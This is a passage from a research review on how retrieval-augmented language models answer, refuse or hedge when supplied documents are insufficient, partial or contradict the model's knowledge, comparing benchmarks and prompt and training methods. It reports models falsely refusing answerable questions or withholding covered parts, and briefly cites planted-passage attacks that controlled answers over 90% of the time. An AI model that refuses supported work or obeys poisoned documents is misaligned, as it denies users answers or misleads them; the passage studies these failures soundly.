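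Joren and colleagues got different results on three public question sets, using Gemini's labels. Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered between 33% and 61% of the questions correctly with insufficient context, and between 67% and 89% with sufficient context. They conclude that models with insufficient context tend to answer wrongly more often than they decline. In the table above, every model declined more often than it answered wrongly, so the conclusion depends on the questions.

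The prompt's wording may also have caused some of the missed refusals. It told the models to use only the search results, but it had no refusal clause and required each reply to end with "The answer is:".

Models declined questions less often with documents than without. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context makes a model more confident. But a prompt that refers to search results has to be reworded when there are none, so the difference in wording may explain part of the drop.

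### Right answers from insufficient context

Joren and colleagues examined the correct answers that models gave with insufficient context. Some may have been lucky guesses, as on yes-or-no questions or when asked which of two bands has more members. Others depended on guessing what an ambiguous question meant. In other cases, the labelling model had made a mistake.

In other cases, the context supplied only part of the answer. One question was about the role that an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* had played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The context listed the film's actresses but not their television roles, so the role had to come from the model's training. For another question, the context described *Mickey's Safari in Letterland* as a video game and named Walt Disney as a voice of Mickey Mouse. The model had to infer that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse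 series.

A context-only instruction forbids the first type of answer but might allow the second, depending on how much inference it permits. Joren and colleagues don't report how many answers were of each type. They believe knowledge from training explains most of the answers, although models still gave right answers after the researchers removed questions the models could answer without documents.

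### Combining sufficiency with confidence

Refusing whenever the context was insufficient would lose all these right answers. Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of whether its answer was correct. For open models, they sampled 20 answers to each question and asked the model five times to judge correctness. This was too expensive for commercial models, so they asked those models for their two most likely answers and the probability of each.

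A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, then used the label and the confidence estimate to predict the risk that the answer would be wrong. The system refused to answer when that risk was above a chosen threshold.

On HotpotQA, compared with using confidence alone, adding the sufficiency label improved Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy by more than 5 points at about 70% coverage, and Gemma 2 27B's by more than 10 points at the strictest thresholds. On Musique, where each question requires two to four linked facts, the label did not improve Gemma's accuracy.

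If the predicted risks are accurate, a developer can set the threshold with the break-even rule. The method doesn't ensure that the model answers only from the supplied documents, though, because a model that is confident enough may still answer from memory.

The labels for this method came from FLAMe, a smaller model that reads the context in pieces of 1,600 tokens. The context counts as sufficient if any single piece does. When an answer needs two facts from different pieces, FLAMe may label each piece insufficient even though the full context is sufficient. The labels are therefore probably least reliable for answers that combine facts, which may be one reason they did not help Gemma on Musique.

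### Training with "I don't know" labels

The same researchers tried to teach Mistral 7B, a small open model, to decline to answer. They trained it on 2,000 examples from each of two question sets. In one version, every example kept its correct answer. In two others, they replaced 20% of the answers with "I don't know", choosing them at random in one and only from examples with insufficient context in the other.

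| Training | Musique: right | Musique: wrong | Musique: declined | HotpotQA: right | HotpotQA: wrong | HotpotQA: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 59.4% | 11.8% | 46.6% | 44.2% | 9.2% |
| Correct answers only | 31.4% | 68.6% | 0% | 43.4% | 56.6% | 0% |
| "I don't know", random | 23.0% | 75.8% | 1.2% | 41.6% | 57.6% | 0.8% |
| "I don't know", insufficient context | 23.0% | 74.8% | 2.2% | 41.2% | 56.8% | 2.0% |

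All the trained versions declined less often than the untrained model. According to the paper's introduction, fine-tuning can raise the refusal rate, but the rate is higher only relative to that of a model trained on correct answers alone.

The trial is weak evidence against this kind of training in general. Results varied a lot between saved versions of the model, and the researchers kept the one with the most correct answers, which favours versions that seldom decline to answer.

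### Marking each part separately

The student's question comes from *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026), a pilot study that scores each part of a reply. Mohammadi wrote five questions with three parts each, on UK immigration, international education and software tools. For each question he wrote six sets of reference material. Three covered one part each, one covered the first and second parts, one covered the first and third, and one covered all three. This made 30 cases, with 50 covered parts and 40 uncovered. Mohammadi recorded which parts each set covered, so the labels did not depend on a model's judgement.

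He also designed the incomplete sets to tempt models into unsupported conclusions. One set says that visa applicants must pay a health surcharge and that their dependants have the same healthcare entitlement as they do. It does not say what applicants get for paying the surcharge, but a model could easily conclude that healthcare is free for the whole family.

In Mohammadi's experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B each answered every case five times under two prompts. The basic prompt introduced the reference material without explaining how to use it. The other added two sentences telling the model to answer only from the material and, if the material did not cover part of the question, to "say so for that part instead of answering it from your own knowledge".

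| Result | Haiku, basic | Haiku, instructed | Llama, basic | Llama, instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claim on an uncovered part | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| Unsupported claim added to a covered part | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| Covered part withheld | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |

The instruction almost eliminated gap-filling. Haiku still answered every part of a question that the documents covered, but Llama left 7% of the covered parts unanswered, which amounts to a false refusal of part of a question.

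Chandradevan and colleagues found much smaller effects when they added one sentence to a search agent's prompt. Their sentence did not mention memory, and their agents had to finish with a single short answer. Mohammadi's instruction, by contrast, told the model not to use its own knowledge and let it leave one part of the question unanswered. He also counted a reply as correct if it skipped the uncovered part without saying so, even though the instruction required the model to point out the gap.

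The pilot shows that these two models can follow a part-by-part instruction on 30 cases. It did not test the usual two-outcome instruction, so it does not show how many covered parts the models would have withheld if told to reply "not found".

### Strengthening

With the instruction, the models rarely added new facts. Most of the remaining errors made a statement in the material stronger, which Mohammadi calls strengthening. "Many job sites prohibit bots" became "no" when the user asked whether bots were allowed. "Most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5". Where the material required a lawful basis "such as consent or a contract", the model told the user that explicit consent was necessary.

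These errors are hard to notice because the answer closely resembles the source. A student whose course requires 7.0 would find 6.5 in the cited document and might not realise that the model had dropped the word "most". The document was less precise than the question, but the model treated it as giving an exact answer.

Strengthening is also hard to measure. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged all the replies, including its own, and Mohammadi checked three samples of 30 parts each by hand without seeing its verdicts. He and the judge agreed on 28 parts in the first sample. He then added a category for covered parts with an unsupported claim, and they agreed on only 18 in the next sample. After he clarified the rules, they agreed on 20 in the last sample, and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, agreed with him on 22. Mohammadi found mistakes in his own labels as well as the judges'.

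He then had Sonnet score the same replies. Under Sonnet's scoring, the rate of unsupported claims on covered parts rose from 2% to 17% for the instructed Haiku and from 8% to 19% for the instructed Llama. Their rates on uncovered parts rose only to 2% and 9%, respectively. The finding that the instruction stops gap-filling therefore holds under both judges, but the amount of strengthening remains uncertain.

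The comparison between the models also depended on the judge. Without the instruction, Haiku handled 10 percentage points more of the parts correctly than Llama when Haiku was the judge, but the two models did not clearly differ when Sonnet was the judge.

Mohammadi also tried RAGAS faithfulness, a common automatic measure of how many statements in a reply the context supports. It flagged unsupported statements in all 20 replies he tested, including 5 that he had judged to have none, partly because it counts "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement. It therefore penalises a model for pointing out a gap in the context.

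### Answers less precise than asked

Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *CLADE*, tested what models do when a page names only a broad category. In one example, the question is which disease the drug lovastatin treats, and the expected answer is a specific inherited form of hyperlipidemia (high levels of fat in the blood), but the page mentions only "hyperlipidemia". RefusalBench would require a refusal here, under its category for the wrong level of detail.

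One experiment used 130 questions with pages that named the disease. The researchers made two versions of each page, one that replaced the disease with its broader category and one that left out the sentences mentioning the disease. The models chose from five diseases and "Not enough information to tell". These are the averages for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Page | Right | Wrong | Declined |
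|---|---|---|---|
| Names the disease | 70.2% | 10.5% | 19.2% |
| Names only the category | 49.3% | 20.0% | 30.8% |
| Does not mention the disease | 36.9% | 14.9% | 48.2% |

Neither edited page contains the answer, but the models in this experiment declined 17 percentage points less often when the page included the category. Right answers rose by about 12 points and wrong answers by 5. Rayeed and colleagues emphasise the extra wrong answers, but the extra guesses would be worth making unless a wrong answer did more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a right answer did good.

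The answer key also left out some correct answers. For the antibiotic moxifloxacin, the key listed one kind of pneumonia, and some models chose Legionnaires' disease, which the drug also treats.

Rayeed and colleagues then told the models to decline when a page named a disease's broad category but not the disease itself. Refusals rose by 15.2 points on those pages, but they also rose by 14.0 points on pages that mentioned neither the disease nor the category, and by 9.1 points on pages that named the disease. The instruction made the models refuse more often overall without making them much better at recognising an imprecise answer. The models in Mohammadi's study had less trouble with a similar instruction when a whole topic was missing, which is probably easier to notice than a missing detail.

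The multiple-choice format did not let models give the category and explain that the page is no more specific, which may be the best reply. When the researchers removed the options for 120 questions, no model named the exact disease from a page that gave only the category. Depending on the model, between 17.5% and 45% of the replies to those pages gave the category. The researchers treat these replies as failures, but "lovastatin treats hyperlipidemia" is faithful to the page and probably more useful than a refusal.

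### When a partly supported question counts as answerable

Many researchers label a question unanswerable if any necessary evidence is missing. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) applies this rule to answers that depend on two facts, so a model with only one of them should usually decline. *SURE-RAG* (2026) puts partial evidence in the same class as passages that are merely on topic, and treats any answer based on partial evidence as unsafe.

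von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026), in *The RAT*, count a search as successful only if it finds every relevant document. After an unsuccessful search, the model passes only by declining. On HotpotQA, where each question has two relevant paragraphs, one search method found both for 20.7% of the questions. With that method, the three models tested each answered between 30% and 33% of the questions correctly, but their pass rates were 14%, 34% and 50%.

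Qwen3.5 9B had the highest pass rate. Its reported rates imply that about 19 of every 100 replies were correct but counted as failures because a document was missing. Some of these answers may have come from the one paragraph the search did find, and others from the model's memory or from a different passage with the same information.

In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, "degraded" context still contains the full answer. The paper labels questions with this context as answerable, which makes it appear more lenient, but the label does not cover questions with part of the answer missing.

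A few scoring schemes allow for partial answers. *MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of conversations written by people, labels partly answerable questions separately. On these questions, a complete "I don't know" scores 0, while a partial answer gets a normal quality score. The prompt, however, offers only the usual two outcomes, an answer or a refusal if "no answer can be found in the documents". Models generally scored lower on partly answerable questions than on fully answerable ones.

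A successor, *MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026), raised the share of partly answerable and unanswerable questions from 15% to 28%. Its prompt also tells models to ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous, but models did badly on those questions because they usually assumed one meaning and answered on that basis.

Trust-Align, a method for training models to refuse, goes further and counts a question as answerable if the documents support at least one claim in the answer. The rules would treat the three replies to the student's question as follows.

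| Rule | Full refusal | Partial answer | Gap filled from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| All evidence must be present | Correct | Missed refusal | Missed refusal |
| Partly answerable questions have their own label | Scores 0 | Scored on quality | Scored on quality |
| One supported claim is enough | False refusal | Acceptable response | Acceptable response, with one unsupported claim |
| Each part has its own label | Two parts wrongly withheld | All parts correct | One unsupported claim |

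The choice of rule can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose the documents fully cover 60 of 100 questions, partly cover 20 and do not cover the other 20. Models A and B both answer the 60 correctly and refuse the 20 that are not covered, but Model A gives partial answers to the 20 partly covered questions, while Model B refuses them.

If partly covered questions count as unanswerable, model A has a missed-refusal rate of 50% (20 of 40) and model B makes no errors. If they count as answerable, model A makes no errors and model B has a false-refusal rate of 25% (20 of 80). A developer who wanted partial answers would choose the wrong model if the test counted these questions as unanswerable.

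## Documents that contradict the model's knowledge or are wrong

In most of the tests so far, the documents either gave a true answer or gave none. When a document contradicts what the model learned in training, a model told to answer only from the documents can fail by ignoring the instruction and answering from memory or, if the document is wrong, by following the instruction and repeating the error.

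In the earlier ferry example, the chatbot's memory of a 15-euro fee was right and last year's price list was wrong. Now suppose the fee has just risen and the search returns a new price list with a fee of 18 euros. A reply of "15 euros" would break the instruction and also be wrong. In both cases the document conflicts with the model's memory, and the model may have no way to tell which is out of date.

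### Swapped names and quoted speakers

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), Longpre and colleagues created conflicts by replacing the answer in a passage with a different name, date or place. They used only questions that a model had answered correctly from the original passage. They then counted how often it gave the original answer (p_o), the substitute (p_s) or something else, and calculated a memorization ratio:

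M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

If a model gives the original answer 30% of the time, the substitute 50% and something else 20%, the ratio of original answers to original and substitute answers combined is 30/80, or 37.5%. Refusals count as "something else", so the ratio excludes them. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, summarises the 2021 result as models ignoring the document about 47% of the time.

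A year later, Chen, Zhang and Choi reported a much lower ratio in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022). It was below 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA for a system they had trained with many passages per question. The system relied more on memory when its passages were less likely to contain the answer, so it may have learned in training how much to rely on them.

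*Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (2023) tried to solve the problem with prompts that present the document as a narrator's statement and ask for the narrator's opinion. In the ferry example, the prompt would state that a narrator says the fee is 10 euros, then ask what the fee is according to the narrator. A remembered fact about ferries does not answer that question, so the model should be more likely to use the document.

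*FaithfulRAG* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested prompts of this kind on four question sets, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Scores rose in 11 of the 12 comparisons, by 0.5 to 7.9 points.

Zhang and colleagues also examined the kinds of error that remained when documents contradicted a model's memory. An over-confidence error is an answer from memory, and an incorrect-match error is a wrong answer that the model took from the document. The decoding method in the last row gives the document more influence over each word the model chooses.

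| Method | MuSiQue: from memory | MuSiQue: wrong match | SQuAD: from memory | SQuAD: wrong match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 13.6% | 5.2% | 16.4% | 7.1% |
| Faithfulness prompt | 9% | 6.4% | 9% | 14.1% |
| Faithfulness decoding | 7.3% | 14.3% | 9% | 16.4% |

On SQuAD, the faithfulness prompt nearly halved the answers from memory, but the combined rate of the two kinds of error hardly changed (23.5% and 23.1%). The decoding method increased the combined rate on both question sets. Zhang and colleagues argue that suppressing a model's knowledge makes it worse at interpreting the document. Their method has the model first write down what it knows about the question, then uses those facts to find the relevant parts of the document.

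### Why crude and fluent passages gave opposite results

In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023), Xie and colleagues gave models coherent passages that supported a different answer, instead of swapping one name for another. According to Jeripity Venkata, the models followed a single such passage about 96% of the time. They seemed easier to persuade than models had in the 2021 study.

The usual explanation is that a swap leaves traces of the original. In one passage from *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, which also uses swaps, the coach Don Shula breaks a record. The swap changes his name to Linda Warren, but the next sentence still reads "Shula retired". Another altered passage has a programme that "aired on the Pakistan Navy (NBC)". A model can use these traces to recover the original answer, or at least to notice that something is wrong. A passage written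 around the false answer has no such traces and can include reasons to believe that answer.

The explanation is plausible, but coherence may not account for the whole gap, because the two studies used models from different generations. Jeripity Venkata, who relies on this explanation, acknowledges that his experiments did not vary coherence.

However, Xie and colleagues also found that when one passage supported a model's remembered answer and another contradicted it, the model tended to favour the supporting passage.

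### ClashEval and FaithEval

Two later benchmarks treat different responses to a false document as correct. *ClashEval* (2024) reports what models did when only their earlier answer or only the document was correct.

| Model | Only memory right: repeated the document | Only memory right: kept own answer | Only document right: used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 88.1% |
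| Gemini 1.5 | 49.0% | 38.8% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 84.1% |

Claude Opus and GPT-4o used correct documents equally often, but GPT-4o repeated false ones almost twice as often. So Opus was better at telling correct documents from false ones, not simply more likely to keep its own answers. *ClashEval* counts repeating a false document as a fault, which it calls "context bias".

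FaithEval (Ming et al., 2025) counts the same behaviour as a success. *aiXamine* (2025), which describes a suite of safety tests that includes FaithEval, reports that FaithEval has 4,992 pairs of questions and contexts. These cover three tasks. If the context lacks the answer, the model should reply "unknown" or something similar. If parts of the context contradict each other, it should report the conflict. If the context contradicts common knowledge, it should answer as though the context were true.

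A model that behaves like Opus would lose points on FaithEval's third task for the same replies that gain it points on ClashEval. A single score for "handling knowledge conflicts" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which response the test counts as correct.

### Tasks that need the document, memory or both

In most of these experiments, the model was supposed to answer from the text. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) instead kept the underlying facts the same and varied which source the model was supposed to use.

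To find out what each model believed, they first asked it, in several wordings, whether each possible answer to a question was correct. They kept a question only if the model consistently judged one answer correct and the others incorrect. They then paired the question with a passage that supported that answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it implausibly. For example, if the model attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a boulder, the plausible contradiction would attribute them to the gravity of Mars and the implausible one to a dance party.

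The models had five tasks: copy a sentence from the passage, answer only from the passage, answer only from memory, combine the two sources, or report both answers from a pair of contradictory passages. Every task except copying was multiple choice, with four options. These are the accuracy figures for the passage-only and memory-only tasks.

| Model and permitted source | Passage agrees | Plausible contradiction | Implausible contradiction |
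|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, memory only | 89.2% | 33.7% | 71.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, memory only | 76.7% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| Mistral-7B, memory only | 62.6% | 18.4% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, passage only | 87.4% | 70.2% | 41.6% |
| Mistral-7B, passage only | 65.3% | 28.5% | 38.2% |

In the memory-only task, the prompt told models to ignore the supplied material and answer from their own belief. A plausible false passage still lowered GPT-5.2's score by more than 55 points. An implausible one lowered it much less, which supports the idea that coherent evidence is harder for models to ignore. The passage-only task is closer to a context-only instruction, and models did worse on it when the passage contradicted their beliefs than when it agreed with them. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with agreeing ones.

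Some of that gap may come from the questions. One asks for the most common occupation in an Indian village, and the contradictory passage says only that many residents work in fields such as IT, medicine and trading. A strict reader would decline to answer, but none of the four options allowed that.

Adding an explanation to the plausible false passage strengthened its effect. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 85.5% in the passage-only task and fell from 25.7% to 4.1% in the memory-only task. Repeating the passage raised accuracy by about as much in the passage-only task and lowered it less in the memory-only task.

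Sun and colleagues also tried weaker and stronger instructions on two small models. Replacing neutral wording with "You MUST strictly and exclusively use" raised Mistral-7B's average score from 46.5% to 49.5% but cut OLMo2-7B's from 44.5% to 30.8%. They conclude that wording changes the scores but not the overall pattern. Their detailed figures for Mistral support this in the memory-only task, but in the passage-only task the pattern is reversed. With neutral wording, Mistral scored 57.5% when the passage plausibly contradicted its knowledge and 44.8% when the passage agreed, whereas in the main results it did far better with agreeing passages. The test is therefore weak evidence about whether firmer wording can make a model stick to a document.

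The same bias can affect scoring. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o judge 50 free-text replies against the expected answers. Its agreement with human judges was 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.90 between the two humans. One passage recommended treating toothache with sandpaper and motor oil, and the reply repeated this faithfully. GPT-4o marked the reply incorrect because the advice was dangerous, despite instructions not to check facts. A test of strict faithfulness that uses a judge model may therefore penalise some replies for following a false document.

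### Three situations with different results

Jeripity Venkata argues that earlier studies disagreed because they tested different situations. He distinguishes three, which he calls regimes, and names the factor he expects to matter most in each.

| Situation | Main factor |
|---|---|
| The model sees one document, and nothing brings up its own answer | How coherent and assertive the document is |
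| The model's own answer and a conflicting document are both in play | How well the model knows the fact |
| The task specifies which source to use | The task |

He tested five models on 450 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each document was one sentence with a wrong answer, such as the wrong director for a film. In the first situation, the prompt contained only that sentence and the question. In the second, the model had already given its own answer, and the user then said that a new source gave a different one. In the third, which used 100 of the questions, he either restricted the model to the document or told it to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. These are the rates at which models gave the document's false answer.

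| Model | Document alone | After giving own answer | "Only the document" | "Your own knowledge" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 100% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 100% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 100% | 70.8% |

The instruction had the largest effect on four of the five models. For DeepSeek, giving its own answer first reduced its rate by more than the instruction did. The last two columns appear to leave out replies that gave neither answer, because the paper's breakdown by popularity implies lower averages. According to a note on that breakdown, the document-only rates were 91% or higher, so some models may have occasionally declined to answer.

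After models had given their own answers, they followed the document less often on famous facts than on obscure ones. Claude followed it 95.3% of the time for the least viewed third of Wikipedia subjects and 71.7% for the most viewed third, while Llama's rate fell from 84.6% to 53.8%. The way the conversation presented the earlier answer also mattered. GPT-5.5 still followed the document 98.2% of the time when a single message only told it what it had previously said.

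The near-perfect compliance in the "only the document" column seems to contradict Sun and colleagues' results, but the two studies used very different documents. Jeripity Venkata's sentence states the answer outright, so the model only has to copy it. Many of Sun and colleagues' passages need interpretation, so a model's prior beliefs can influence the answer more. Company documents are probably more like those passages.

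The paper relies on other teams' work to explain what happens inside the models. Attention heads, which carry information from one place in a text to another, seem to specialise to some degree, with some mostly bringing in information from the document and others mostly bringing in remembered facts. A model may favour memory over the document if the heads that copy from the document fail to retain the information, or if later layers that store knowledge overwrite it. The paper uses these two faults to explain why even an irrelevant document can suppress a remembered answer, but both would make the remembered answer more likely.

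This single-author paper has other mistakes. Its discussion gives 94.6% as the rate at which GPT-5.5 followed the document for famous facts, but in the results that is the rate for obscure facts, and the rate for famous ones is 71.0%. One of the four contradictions the paper claims to resolve seems to compare Xie and colleagues' study with itself, listed under another author's name. These errors do not affect the measured rates, but they weaken the paper's claim to have unified the earlier literature.

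### Questions that need both sources

A false statement in a document can also affect conclusions that the document does not state. If a document places Paris in Italy, a model that accepts this should conclude that the Eiffel Tower is in Italy too. To do so, it has to set aside its knowledge that Paris is in France while still using its knowledge that the tower is in Paris.

*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) tested models on yes-or-no questions about causes, using premises that either agreed with or contradicted the models' knowledge. GPT-4o and the reasoning version of GPT-5 were right at least 90% of the time when the premise agreed with their knowledge. When it contradicted their knowledge, accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as guessing. Models sometimes ignored the premise and sometimes applied it too broadly.

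The questions may be part of the difficulty. One asks whether excessive rain promotes the growth of cacti, given the premise that such rain makes deserts expand. Accepting that premise doesn't obviously imply a yes. For a developer, the more practical problem is that a ban on outside knowledge would also exclude the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, which the model needs in order to answer.

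### Missing and misleading evidence compared

Setiawan's *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* tested whether a refusal clause protects users against false documents. The benchmark, GRAB-RAG, repeats the same questions with four sets of five passages.

| Condition | Passages | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive | Five that support the answer, with repeats where necessary | Answer |
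| Degraded | Three that support the answer and two distractors | Answer |
| Missing | Five distractors | Refuse |
| Misleading | One altered to give a false answer and four distractors | Refuse |

He drew 500 questions each from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. A program made the false passages by replacing the answer with something of the same type, such as another person or a date 20 years earlier. It could do this cleanly for 202 of the Natural Questions items and 330 of the HotpotQA items, and the comparison between missing and misleading evidence uses only those.

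Setiawan tested Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-7B (7 billion) and Llama-3.1-8B (8 billion), using compressed versions that fit on a home computer's graphics card. He compared five policies for deciding whether to answer or abstain.

The first policy is a prompt that restricts the model to the documents. The second adds a refusal clause, and the third also has the model reason about whether the information is sufficient before it decides.

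The other two policies start with the refusal-clause prompt, then ask the same question again without documents. If the model declines the second time or reports confidence below 50 out of 100, both policies keep its first answer. Otherwise, the fourth policy compares the two answers and refuses if they differ. The fifth uses a separate model to check whether any passage contradicts the answer from memory, and refuses if one does.

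These are averages over the three models and two question sets. "Good answers withheld" is the False Abstention Cost described earlier, measured with supportive passages. It is zero for the refusal-clause policy by definition.

| Policy | Answered, evidence missing | Answered, evidence misleading | Answered, evidence supportive | Good answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents only | 6.2% | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
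| With refusal clause | 0.3% | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% |
| With reasoning about sufficiency | 0% | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Comparison with own answer | 0.1% | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| Contradiction check | 0.2% | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

The paper reports that models given the refusal clause answered no more than 3% of the time when the evidence was missing. One altered passage raised the average to 41.6%. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted error, 3% were correct, and the rest were wrong in some other way.

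The results behind this average differed by question set. With the refusal clause, models answered about 63% of the misleading questions from Natural Questions but only 20% of those from HotpotQA. Setiawan suggests that a swap in HotpotQA often breaks the link between two facts, so the model detects that the passages are inconsistent. The explanation for the 2021 results is similar, but here the clues led models to refuse instead of answering from memory.

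He checked 200 of the altered passages by hand and judged 13% of them broken, such as one in which Indonesia fought the Samuel Adams Brewery. Leaving out the broken passages raised the average answer rate for misleading evidence across all five policies only from 33.0% to 34.1%, so they explain little of the result.

When every passage supported the answer, the clause also turned 378 of 3,000 replies from answers into false refusals. By exact matching, 173 of those answers had been right and 205 wrong, although some of the "wrong" ones were near misses. False Abstention Cost does not include any of these refusals.

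### Why a sufficiency test cannot detect a false statement

The refusal clause tells the model to refuse when the context doesn't contain enough information to answer. In one of Setiawan's passages, Ram Nath Kovind originally took office as President of India in July 2017. The altered version keeps the date and office but names Jaime Jarrín. Both versions contain an answer to the question of who the president is, so both are sufficient context under Joren and colleagues' definition, which deliberately does not require the context to be true.

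A model that replies "Jaime Jarrín" has therefore followed the prompt, because it used only the documents and the condition for refusing did not apply. GRAB-RAG reasonably counts the reply as a failure because the user receives a false answer. Asking the model to reason about whether the documents are sufficient cannot help much, since careful reasoning leads to the same conclusion. A sufficiency test could, however, have rejected the facts from unrelated questions that Canedo supplied under a strict prompt.

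To detect a false statement, a model needs something to compare it with, such as another passage, a date or its own memory. GRAB-RAG's other four passages do not contain the answer, so they rarely help. Memory does not help much either, because the models answered only 12% of these questions correctly without documents. On most of the questions, they therefore had no correct answer for misleading context to overwrite. Setiawan writes that such context overwrites what the models would otherwise have answered, but he compares their accuracy with what they achieved when they had the correct passage.

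That also limits what the 3% figure means. GRAB-RAG included no large models, and models that knew more might have corrected the document more often, or refused. In Jeripity Venkata's test, however, large models that almost certainly knew many of the facts still gave the false answer when the prompt restricted them to the document.

### The cost of checking against memory

Withholding answers when the document's answer differed from the model's own reduced the answer rate on misleading questions from 41.6% to 13.3%, but it also removed half of the good answers when the documents were fully supportive. This happened because a disagreement doesn't show which answer is wrong, and with these models it was usually the one from memory.

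Suppose that 5 of every 100 questions bring up a false document, and that the model reads every document correctly but also answers every question from memory, where it is right 12% of the time. A check that blocks the document's answer whenever memory disagrees with it will block about 84 of the 95 right answers and nearly all of the 5 wrong ones. This is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does about 17 times as much harm as a right one does good. If memory were right 80% of the time, the check would block 19 right answers, and the threshold would fall to about 4.

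The models in the study often declined to answer from memory, which prevented some of these losses. Phi-4-mini declined 95% of the HotpotQA questions, so the check rarely applied, and its answer rate on misleading questions fell only from 13.6% to 13.0%. When models answered from memory, their stated confidence averaged 91 out of 100, so the confidence cut-off removed very few bad guesses.

The contradiction check withheld fewer good answers, but it lets a wrong answer through when the altered passage and the model's memory both contain it.

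Setiawan also ran the contradiction check using the true answer instead of the model's memory, with Llama on Natural Questions. With supportive passages, the share of good answers withheld fell from 30.5% to 1.1%, while the answer rate on misleading questions stayed about the same. Most of those good answers had therefore been withheld because the model's memory was poor. With degraded passages, the check still withheld 58.3% of good answers, perhaps because it mistook distractors for contradictions. A system in real use would not have the true answer, and Setiawan presents both checks as diagnostic tools, not remedies.

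### Whether a model should repeat a false document

Researchers disagree about what a model should do when it has reason to doubt a document. The strict view is that it should report what the document says. The training method *Context-DPO* (2024) rewards answers that follow a deliberately false context and labels the true answers "stubborn". *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks* (2025) also uses false contexts, so that a model cannot succeed by relying only on what it has learned.

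Both projects use false contexts as a convenient way to check whether a model answered from the document or from memory, since a correct answer from a true document could have come from either. These contexts stand in for cases where the document is right and the model is out of date.

When developers use context-only instructions, the document is often right where it contradicts the model's knowledge. A ferry company's price list, for example, is almost always a better guide to its fees than what a model learned in training. Having the model follow the list strictly also lets the company fix a wrong answer by correcting the list. If the model could depart from the list, a correction might have no effect, and staff would have trouble finding out why.

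The case for flagging conflicts is stronger when the documents come from the open web or a collection that anyone can add to. Setiawan cites findings that about a quarter of contexts retrieved from the web contain conflicting information, and that attackers who planted five passages per question succeeded more than 90% of the time. If a model always follows its documents, such attackers can control its answers. RGB's prompt reflected this concern by instructing models to warn about factual errors and supply the right answer.

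Flagging works only if a model can recognise a conflict and will report it. Sun and colleagues gave models two contradictory passages and asked for an answer that reflected both. When the contradictions were plausible, four open models chose exactly the two right options in at most 1.3% of cases. GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 on a measure that gives partial credit, which is lower than the score of about 67 for choosing just one of the two right options. These models mostly failed to report a disagreement between two passages they had been given, and a disagreement between a passage and a model's memory is presumably harder to notice.

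Jeripity Venkata suggests telling models to check claims against their own knowledge when a source is unverified. His results show that some models can follow such an instruction, but he did not test it against attackers. The instruction would also do harm with private documents, where the model's knowledge is usually worse than the source. A warning based on the model's own knowledge breaks a strict rule to answer only from the source, so a developer who wants such warnings has to allow them explicitly.

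A reply that attributes the claim to a dated document is acceptable on both views. "Last year's price list gives a fee of 10 euros" uses only the document, remains true after the fee has changed, and gives the customer a reason to check. The model can write this only if the passage or the system supplies a date. A developer can also set different rules for different sources, for example by telling the model to treat the company's current price list as authoritative and to attribute anything from the web to the page it came from.

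## Training models to answer or refuse from documents

Training changes a model's parameters to make it more likely to answer only from the supplied documents, whereas an instruction to do so has to be given each time the model runs. Results so far have been mixed. Preference training raised OLMo 2's refusal accuracy in RefusalBench, but Mistral 7B declined less often after training on "I don't know" labels, and a Qwen model trained with irrelevant documents refused questions that a helpful document answered. The methods below either train on both documents that contain the answer and documents that lack it, or reward the model for judging when it is likely to be right.

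### How Trust-Align builds its examples

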